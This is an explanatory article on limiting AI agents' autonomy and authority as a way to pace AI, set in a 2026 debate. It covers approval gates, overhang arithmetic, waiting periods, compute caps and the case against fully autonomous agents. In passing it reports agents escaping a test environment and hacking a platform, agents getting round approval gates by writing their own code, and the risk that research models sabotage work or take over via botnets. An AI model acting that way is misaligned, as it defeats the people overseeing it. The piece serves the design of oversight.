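# Limiting the Autonomy and Authority of AI Agents as a Way to Pace AI

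## What limiting an AI agent's autonomy means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. It can search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or send a payment, then use the result to choose its next step, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Limiting an agent's autonomy means setting which steps it may take without a person deciding or checking, and keeping those limits even when the agent becomes good enough to manage without the check. Firms have long placed similar limits on employees. A new accounts clerk may know how to transfer a million pounds and still need a second signature to do it.

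In 2026 this rather ordinary idea became part of a much larger debate about whether and how to slow AI down. Most proposals in that debate concern how fast companies build more capable systems, while a limit on autonomy restricts what finished systems may do.

### How an agent works

Suppose a joinery firm with six employees uses an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. The owner gives the agent the goal of paying every invoice that matches an order and flagging the rest. The agent consists of a large language model, which is a program that produces text, and ordinary software that connects the model to the firm's mailbox, order records and bank account.

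The software sends the model the goal and a list of the tools it can use. The model writes a short plan and then a tool call, which is a line of text in a fixed format requesting one action, such as opening the latest email from the timber merchant. The software performs the action and returns the result to the model as text, in this case an invoice for £1,840. The model then requests the matching order, which is for £1,480. Two digits have been swapped, so the model emails the merchant to ask for a correction and moves on to the next invoice. The cycle of plan, tool call and result repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model reports that it has finished.

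The model has no direct access to the bank account. It produces requests, which the surrounding software either executes or doesn't, so a limit need not rely on the model behaving well. The owner can leave the payment tool off the agent's list of tools, or set the software to hold each payment until she clicks "yes". The second option is an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait until a person or another authorised checker agrees. The gate works only if the agent has no other way to get the same result, and an agent that can write and run its own code may find one.

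### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system can do if nothing restrains it. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or checking. Authority is what it has the power and permission to do, such as spend money or change live software. At the joinery firm, each of these can change while the others stay the same, though they are easy to confuse because a product launch often raises all three at once.

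Suppose the agent is allowed to make payments of up to £500, and the owner approves each one. If the firm switches to a newer model that can read handwritten delivery notes and catch duplicate invoices, capability goes up, while the limit and the approvals stay the same. If she instead keeps the old model and the old limit but stops approving each payment and only reviews a list on Friday afternoons, autonomy goes up. If she has always worked from the Friday list but now raises the limit to £20,000 and lets the agent change suppliers' bank details, authority goes up, while capability and supervision stay the same. A mistake can then cost the firm much more before she reviews the list.

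*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the general case for this separation. It treats autonomy as a design decision, since developers can choose how much the user takes part without changing the model, the tools or the setting. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a modest one can run unattended on a narrow task. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, and which depends partly on the tools available. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs unsupervised in the background all day, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. Authority, as defined above, largely overlaps with this access to tools but emphasizes permission.

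In the essay's definition of autonomy, an agent's "user" may be another AI system. An agent that asks a second agent for approval at every step would have low autonomy under that definition, even if no human ever looked. It would be highly autonomous under the definition used above, because no person decides or checks what it does. The second definition is the useful one for anyone hoping to keep people in charge.

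An autonomy cap is a limit on autonomy or authority that stays in place even if capability grows. At the joinery firm, that would mean keeping the £500 limit and the owner's approval after the better model arrives. The model could then handle more autonomy than it has. This gap is called deployment overhang, and it is the intended result of a working cap.

Caps can also cover an agent's dealings with other agents. The invoice agent might start a second agent, called a subagent, to chase late credit notes. If the subagent starts a third agent, there are two layers below the first. Spawn depth is the number of such layers allowed. A fully autonomous agent, by contrast, can set and carry out its own steps, including writing and running new code, with no human constraint. Some researchers think nobody should build one.

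### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the worry about speed comes from the use of agents for AI research itself. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by that loop. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a spectrum in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a future model builds its successor, and that one builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei says that AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon. The loop does not have to end in an explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also covers cases where AI only multiplies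 the speed of progress, or where the gains quickly fizzle out. It argues that even in less extreme cases, faster AI research would probably speed up the processes that create risks more than those that reduce them, such as technical safety work and deliberation inside the companies.

### The pacing debate of 2026

Pacing AI means deliberately choosing how fast it advances or takes effect, rather than halting it. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". By early August, 1,324 had signed (Willison, 2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier together. They asked the US government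 to support an international effort to build those tools.

The AI workers described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them and said they wanted the option of a pause, backed by a third party, rather than a pause itself. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so the labs want rules that bind everyone at once and that a neutral party can verify.

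The letter's request is narrow, which helps explain its broad support. Signatories include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist), and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* collects statements from signatories with very different views. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Support also varied by company. By a rough count that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed on the first day, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind.

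A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident changed the views of people who had no history of wanting to slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

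In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. This went further than the letter, which had said only that society "may need the option to buy time". Amodei gave two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance drastically faster since about that summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident. It did little harm, but he worries about a group of agents with the same bad tendencies and more ability. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

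He also answers an obvious question, which is what anyone would do with the extra time. In 2023, when an earlier open letter called for a pause, he thought there was no good answer, because the models of the day could not act as agents in any coherent way and so had little to teach about how agents go wrong. Now they can. An extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making a system's goals and conduct match what its developers intend, could in his view greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

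- Outside evaluators get continuing, employee-like access to each frontier company. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

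Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to who was proposing to set the speed, though not to slowing down. By his account, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. His point also applies to autonomy caps, because a company can lift a cap that it sets for its own products.

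In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice. He warns that if politicians become alarmed before a mechanism has been worked out, they will choose a crude one, such as shutting down a lab or two. He sorts the possible mechanisms into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, especially compute, the processing power used for training and research. They are easy to measure and agree on, but he suspects they are also fairly easy to game. Safety gates are standards that a developer must meet before developing further. Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would need all three, in sequence.

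He also distinguishes pacing from safety legislation. Someone can want strict rules against rogue agents without wanting to slow frontier AI development, or oppose nearly all safety rules but still want slower progress to give legislators and cyberdefenders time to react.

### Where an autonomy cap fits

All three of Leicht's types act on AI development, and most of the rest of the debate is also about development. The introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* defines pacing as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities, and names the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level come into existence. Their options range from a temporary pause on improving models to a ceiling on the risk a company may create,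 such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation under five headings, none of which is about what a customer's agent may do without a person: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

Under an autonomy cap, the joinery firm would get next year's better model on time, whereas a speed limit would delay it. The model would read the handwriting and catch the duplicates, but it would still need the owner's approval before it pays.

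A cap can take the form of two of Leicht's types. It could be a safety gate, with agents gaining a permission only after they pass some test, or a speed limit, with permissions widening by a fixed step each year. Input limits have no such counterpart. Lifland and colleagues suggest one input limit that would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers, leaving less for research. This would slow frontier development but could also put many more agents to work, so anyone who worries about AI's effects as well as its progress would want something like a cap alongside it.

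Whether a cap counts as pacing depends on the definition. Under Lifland and colleagues' wording, it counts only if it delays the arrival of more capable systems. It could also count under Leicht's underlying concern, that AI is outrunning society's ability to deal with it, because a cap could hold back the effects even while development continues. Of Amodei's two reasons, a cap most directly addresses the incident, because the problem there was the agents' unsupervised actions.

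Recursive self-improvement is a harder case for a cap on agents' autonomy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose critique of the July letter Mowshowitz reprints, considers human security measures futile once self-improvement starts in earnest, and doubts that stronger oversight would solve the problem. If he is right, a cap is useful only before that point. It could have some effect then, because the agents used inside AI companies are finished systems too. Nolan reports that Anthropic's research from June found its Claude models already writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's own codebase. A cap that covered only customers' agents would not affect that work. One that covered the labs' own agents would limit both use and development, as would the waiting periods that Amodei and others propose before a new model may do AI research.

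## How a limit on autonomy would slow AI progress and its effects

An autonomy cap does not restrict training, so companies can keep building better models, and any slowing has to be indirect. It can happen in one of three ways. If the cap covers agents inside AI companies, people must do or check more of the work that leads to the next model. If it covers customers' agents, mistakes and disruption spread more slowly. And if customers pay less for agents that keep stopping for approval, AI companies have less money to spend on computing power.

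### Fewer unsupervised agents doing AI research

The best evidence on how much agents already speed up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so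 outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

These figures limit how much a cap could slow progress at Anthropic today. If progress runs at twice the old pace and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the gain, removing that assistance entirely would bring the pace down to about 1.2 times the old one. A cap would slow progress less than that, since agents could still work under supervision. The case for capping research agents therefore depends mostly on what later models will do. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but nobody knows how large that acceleration will be. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a think-tank report on the July letter's argument, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but says that how far automation will speed up capabilities is much less well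 understood.

A simple formula shows how human checks would interact with faster agents. Suppose agents do research work s times as fast as people, and a rule keeps a share h of the original work time at human speed, because people must do that part themselves or approve it. The overall speed-up S is then:

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. Suppose a project used to take a research team 100 working days. If agents are 20 times as fast as people and the cap keeps 5% of the work at human speed, people need 5 days for their share and agents do the rest in 4.75. The project takes 9.75 days, a speed-up of about 10.3 times. If the cap keeps 20% at human speed, people need 20 days and agents need 4, so the project takes 24 days and the speed-up is about 4.2 times.

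Now suppose the next models are 100 times as fast as people. The overall speed-up rises from 10.3 to 16.8 if 5% of the work stays at human speed, but only from 4.2 to 4.8 if 20% does. S can't exceed 1/h however fast the agents become, so the limit is 20 in the first case and 5 in the second.

| Share of work time kept at human speed (h) | Overall speed-up, agents 20 times as fast | Overall speed-up, agents 100 times as fast |
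| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| 0% | 20 | 100 |

The main attraction of a strict autonomy cap as a way to pace research is that better agents hardly change the speed of the work, because nearly all the time it still takes is time people spend on it. Without a cap, research speeds up in proportion to the agents. A regulator could set a strict cap without knowing how capable the next model will be.

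The formula assumes, though, that the work is a single sequence of steps done by a fixed number of people, and a company can hire more people. If four reviewers split the 20% evenly, their part takes 5 days instead of 20. The project then takes 9 days, a speed-up of 11.1, and the cap has lost most of its effect. Reviewing doesn't always divide evenly, since someone may need to understand the whole project, but a frontier AI company can afford many reviewers. Agents can also start another project while they wait for an answer. That helps less where each experiment depends on the previous result, but it means a company's output would depend on its total reviewing hours, and a regulator might have to limit how much work each reviewer may approve.

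Some of the other assumptions make the cap look weaker than it might be. For example, the formula leaves out the time spent checking agents' work, which the original human team didn't have to do. If agents write far more code than people did, there could be far more to check.

It also leaves out delays that don't involve people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two: a fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months. If waiting for chips and training runs takes up 10% of the original work time and can't be shortened, agents 20 times as fast produce speed-ups of about 5.2 and 3.0 instead of 10.3 and 4.2. The stricter cap then makes less difference. If reviewers can read while a training run is in progress, approval may add no delay.

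The value of h also may not stay where the regulator set it. Companies can shift towards research that needs fewer approvals, and if reviewers start to skim, h will fall even though the rule hasn't changed. Finally, S measures the speed of research work. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so halving S would not halve the rate at which models improve.

### Slower spread of consequences

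A cap on customers' agents serves a different purpose, which is to limit how much can go wrong before somebody notices. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets.

Suppose 10,000 small firms use the same invoice agent as the joinery firm, and a flaw in the model leads it to accept forged bank details. If the agent may pay up to £500 without approval, and each firm catches the problem after one bad payment, the firms lose at most £5 million in total. With the same flaw and a £20,000 limit, they could lose £200 million. If the owners must approve every payment, some will probably query the unfamiliar account, and the supplier can switch the agent off before most others have paid anything.

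The same reasoning applies to changes other than accidents, such as job losses. An accounts clerk whose approval the agent needs still has a job, or at least part of one. If firms could hand over the whole process as soon as a good enough model arrived, many clerks might lose their jobs at about the same time. Leicht compares pacing to "flattening the curve" of AI progress. A cap on customers' agents could spread AI's effects over a longer period while progress itself stayed fast.

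A broad cap on autonomy would delay useful effects along with harmful ones, which many supporters of pacing wouldn't welcome. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, as saying that almost everyone who signed the July letter wants better chatbots, doctors and science to spread, but doesn't want superintelligence in 2027. Under a broad cap, a hospital whose agent needs a signature to book each scan would lose time every day, even when the agent is right. A narrower cap would delay fewer of these benefits. It could cover payments and changes to live software, which are hard to undo, and leave agents free to read, draft and analyse.

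A cap also won't stop people who ignore it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes work on computer worms that use AI agents to spread. If an attack on one machine fails, another copy of the worm tries a new plan, and defenders have no central point to take offline. Criminals who release such a worm won't build approval gates into it. A badly designed cap might even leave defenders worse off, if they had to wait for approval before disconnecting an infected server.

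### Less revenue to fund computing

Revenue from agents helps pay for the compute used to build later models, and better models then bring in more revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. Clark reports a related argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that smarter models will bring in more revenue from the same hardware, because if a single high-end chip could run a true equivalent of a human software engineer, its rental price should reflect what software engineers earn.

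An autonomy cap weakens this loop because the customer has to keep paying a person as well. Say a task is worth £100 to a firm, and an employee who costs £40 an hour needs half an hour to check the result. The firm should be willing to pay up to £80 for the agent's work. If checking takes two hours, it should pay no more than £20. The loss of revenue would be small for long, valuable tasks that are quick to check, and large for work that is about as hard to check as to do.

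This is probably the slowest and least certain of the effects. AI companies also earn money from chatbots and from agents that people already supervise, and they raise capital against earnings they expect years from now. An investor who thinks a cap is temporary may keep funding data centres. Some customers might buy more readily if they trusted the limits. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced new limits on its own research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

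In the short run, lower demand could speed research up, because an AI company could move the chips that customers' agents stop using to research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how a company might divide its computing, with 19% serving customers and 64% going to research on capabilities. If a cap halved customer use at that company and the spare chips went to research, research computing would grow by about 15%, though the company would have less income for its next data centre. Anyone relying on lost revenue to slow AI progress would therefore need a separate rule about the spare chips.

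### The nearest proposals inside AI companies

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that international scientists have called for a red line: no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval. This proposal comes closest to a true autonomy cap on AI research, and it would apply to a model of any ability. However, it does not specify how often a person must approve, so a manager's single click at the start of a six-month project might satisfy it.

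Most proposals that give numbers instead limit how new the model can be. Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would lengthen what they call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from speeding up research to far surpassing people. It would also delay when the models doing the research could sabotage it or shape the next model to suit their own goals. The group worked out this proposal and several others in about a week and calls them tentative.

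In his November essay, Amodei proposes a similar but shorter delay. He wants a law that would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI [artificial superintelligence] by only 126 days*, quote him describing the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The aim is to set a limit somewhere along his spectrum of self-improvement.

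Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits that long before using the model for research on making future models more capable. In a passage quoted in Reece (2026), *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei concedes that this is much shorter than 60 days, but argues that it still prevents the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and gives researchers more time to study the new model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that safety and security teams may use the model during the wait, and that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

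Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of models, and that progress halts completely during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days. He also objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer period unless competitors do the same, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it.

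Häggström's assumption that work stops during the wait is a generous one. In practice researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind, and for that reason Gould and Bostock find smaller effects. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. Lifland gives estimates for earlier milestones:

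- A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.
- A wait of 14 days would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks.

The results for the longer wait depend on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The actual delay could be much longer or shorter, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are medians of wide distributions.

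The effect of a wait depends heavily on its length. Suppose new models arrive continuously and the speed of research agents doubles every six months. With a 14-day wait, the agents in use would be about 5% slower than the newest ones. They would be about 20% slower with a 60-day wait, 29% with 90 days, and 65% with nine months. If agents' speed instead doubled every month, the 14-day wait would make them about 27% slower. A wait of fixed length therefore has more effect as progress accelerates, which is when Amodei most wants a limit.

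Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Research continues in the meantime, so in Lifland's modelling the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

These waiting periods restrict which models may do AI research, whereas an autonomy cap restricts what any model may do without human oversight. With a minimum age of nine months, the newest model could not do AI research, but a ten-month-old model could run experiments all night with nobody watching. Under an autonomy cap, the newest model could join the research on its first day if a person approved its steps.

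| Limit | Can the newest model do capability research? | Must a person approve the work? | What loosens the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy cap | Yes, at once | Yes, above the cap | A deliberate decision |
| AI Futures age limit | After perhaps nine months | No | Time passing |
| Amodei's proposed law | After 60 to 90 days | No | Time passing, unless an agency extends the wait |
| Anthropic's own wait | After 14 days | No | Time passing |

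The last column matters most for pacing. An age limit loosens over time because the permitted models improve as fast as the frontier, with a delay. If the models of spring 2027 can automate AI research, a nine-month limit would allow them to do so that winter, whether or not anyone has learned to supervise them. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) also describes a "freeze", which sets a capability level above which no model may do AI research. A freeze doesn't loosen over time, but it still doesn't limit what the permitted models do unsupervised.

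### What happens when the cap comes off

The main objection to an autonomy cap is that it replaces a series of small changes, to which society might have adapted, with one large change when the cap is lifted. Training continues while the cap holds, so the deployment overhang (the gap between what agents could do and what they are allowed to do) grows. Lifting the cap makes all the unused autonomy available at once.

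According to the speed-up formula, the more a cap has been slowing research, the bigger the jump in speed when a company drops it. Suppose a cap keeps 20% of research work at human speed. If the company drops it when agents are 20 times as fast as people, the overall speed-up rises from 4.2 to 20, a jump of nearly five times. If the company waits until agents are 100 times as fast, the speed-up rises from 4.8 to 100, a jump of about 21 times.

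The gap may also widen at an increasing rate. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, points out that each new frontier model speeds up the development of its successor, even if the company uses it only internally. A cap would slow that process if it covered the AI companies' own research agents, but not if it covered only customers' agents.

People have discussed overhangs for years in connection with limits on training compute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* criticises the simple view that, once such a limit ends, developers immediately catch up to where they would have been. Developers learn by iterating, and a very large training run goes better if they did a smaller one a year earlier. Ordinary users of agents should also catch up gradually. The joinery firm's owner, who has approved every payment for two years, is unlikely to give an agent control of the bank account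 as soon as the rule ends. Customers would probably take months or years to give agents the autonomy that the rule had prevented.

AI companies differ because their staff already know how to run large numbers of agents, and removing an approval gate may take them an afternoon. They would also have no training to catch up on, because the models under an autonomy cap are already finished and running, whereas the models prevented by a limit on training compute don't yet exist when that limit ends. The objection is therefore strongest for the agents at these companies, which matter most to recursive self-improvement.

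One reply is to raise the cap in steps. AI Impacts suggests the same for compute, where a ceiling that rises gradually would be better than one that simply ends. Equal steps, however, would leave most of the jump in speed until the end. If agents are 100 times as fast as people, lowering the human share of the work from 20% to 15% raises the overall speed-up from 4.8 to 6.3, while lowering it from 5% to zero raises it from 16.8 to 100. Stopping at 2% and 1% on the way would raise the speed-up to about 34, then 50, then 100, so no step would more than double it. A regulator could also pause between steps to see what went wrong, and tighten the cap again if necessary. *AI breakout time* likewise calls for thresholds that can move down as well as up.

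Raising the cap in steps works only if the regulator controls the timing. AI Impacts lists ways a policy can end abruptly, including a court finding it illegal, and recommends looking at how often similar policies have collapsed or been evaded. A competitor that ignores the cap could have the same effect as an abrupt end. The steps must also keep up with the models. If agents become ten times faster in a year and the cap moves only slightly, the overhang grows.

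The other reply is that people can use the time, as Amodei argued in September. Anthropic has already done this on a small scale. While pretraining was postponed, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times, and Parekh reports that its own models did much of the finding. The company also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. An autonomy cap has an advantage over a pause on training because researchers can spend the time studying the newest models at work. Each approval gate also produces a record of what an agent requested and whether a person approved it, which could help people decide when to raise the cap.

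Extra time does not make AI safer by itself, though, and an economic model suggests that the resources given to safety research may matter as much as when new capabilities arrive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra computing for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, but if a company does much of the safety work early, it still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in Gan's baseline, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, a rate nobody has measured. But they suggest that an autonomy cap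 would provide some protection if the chips it frees from serving customers went to safety research. Using those chips for capability research would make the overhang grow faster.

### Cutting research computing instead

A more direct way to slow AI research is to reduce the computing it may use. Larsen and Dean propose doing this in two stages. AI companies would first log every job that runs on their chips, classify each job by whether it helps to improve capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. The companies would then shift computing from capability research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it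 to set up something more durable.

A year is much longer than the few months that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait. A computing cap also leaves less of an overhang, because a company could switch its chips back to research as soon as the rule ended but would still have to train the missing models. In a post that Reece quotes, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI call for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits would restrict capability itself, leaving even less of an overhang.

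Auditors can count chip-hours more easily than they can tell whether a person really made a decision. But classifying the jobs is hard, because much research improves both safety and capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the original web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that additional measures could hold the error to about 6%. The same logs record which model did each job, so auditors could use them to check a waiting period too.

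Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, favours blocking a company's internal use of new models over reallocating its computing. Lifland and Dean consider computing caps about as good as waiting periods or freezes, or slightly better, but say they may change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine a computing cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

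Neither measure would restrict what customers' agents do, and a computing cap could increase the number of these agents. In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap raises the share of computing that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

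## The case against building fully autonomous agents

The limits described so far would restrict what highly autonomous agents do once companies have built them. Some researchers argue that nobody should build them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents hacked the following year. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reached a similar conclusion.

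The argument has four premises:

1. People can hand control of a program to an AI model by degrees, which the authors sort into five levels.
2. The more control people hand over, the greater the risks to them.
3. An agent at the top level writes and runs new code, so it could override any controls that remain.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to make up for this.

The authors conclude that developers should stop at the levels below full autonomy, where people keep some control and the balance of benefit and risk is better.

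### The five levels

The levels depend on how much of a program's behaviour the model decides. The last column applies them to the joinery firm.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does | Software prints the model's summary of an invoice |
| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | What happens on each path | The model marks an invoice "pay" or "query", and ordinary software does the rest |
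| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | What the tools do | The model picks the email tool and writes to the merchant |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist | The model works through the whole mailbox |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus what new code to write and run | Nothing, once it starts | The model writes its own program to reach a bank account that the owner never connected |

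The firm's invoice agent is a multi-step agent. Only systems at the last two levels are AI agents in the sense used here, because the simpler ones don't pursue a goal over many steps.

### How the authors assess the risks

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified 14 recurring values, including accuracy, privacy, safety, efficiency and sustainability. For each value they listed benefits and risks, then judged how these change from one level to the next.

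Some risks, such as factual errors, come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, though more autonomy can make them worse. Suppose the model reads £1,840 as £1,480. A simple processor prints the wrong figure and the owner corrects it. A multi-step agent may pay the wrong amount, mark the account as settled and then reject the merchant's reminder, with each step relying on the first mistake. More autonomy saves more time when the agent is accurate, but when it isn't, someone has to trace and correct a long series of errors.

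Security changes most at the top level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code and may open a breach that nobody foresaw. At the four lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. The authors worry most about safety, because actions that look harmless individually can cause harm together, and people could die if the agent controls surgical equipment or missiles.

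The paper carefully surveys what could go wrong, but it contains no measurements. It does not count accidents or compare the results of running one agent at two levels of autonomy, so the second premise rests on the authors' judgement. The fourth premise is weaker still, because the paper's own table lists the complete automation of complex processes and possible climate breakthroughs as benefits of full autonomy. The paper needed to argue that the risks outweigh these benefits, which is harder than saying that no clear benefit exists.

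Mitchell and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025 but kept the abstract, the definitions and the five levels the same. In the current version, they answer two objections. To people who see no need to distinguish levels of agent, they reply that the lack of distinctions has caused much of the confusion about what agents are. The other objection is that full autonomy is worth having because it could help scientists understand human intelligence, compensate for human irrationality, or come as part of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that helps with climate change and hunger. They reply that if anyone develops AGI, people should still keep some control over it. That reply doesn't settle whether a controlled AGI would deliver the same benefits. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, Mitchell said innovation should now focus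 on guardrails, security and privacy.

### Does risk rise steadily with autonomy?

Fewer checks mean more risk if nothing else changes, but an agent's level alone says little about how dangerous it is. A rough estimate of the expected loss before the next check is:

Expected loss = number of unchecked actions × chance that an action goes wrong × cost of each mistake that nobody can undo

Suppose the joinery firm has an agent that writes and runs its own code to forecast cash flow. It works overnight on a copy of the accounts, on a computer with no network connection. It takes 500 actions, 1% of them go wrong, and each mistake wastes about £2 of somebody's time, so the expected loss is £10. A simpler system only fills in the details of supplier payments, and the owner checks after every ten. It gets only 0.1% of payments wrong, but each mistake sends £20,000 to a stranger. The expected loss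 between checks is £200, so the less autonomous system is 20 times as risky. If the owner lets it make 500 payments between checks, the expected loss rises to £10,000.

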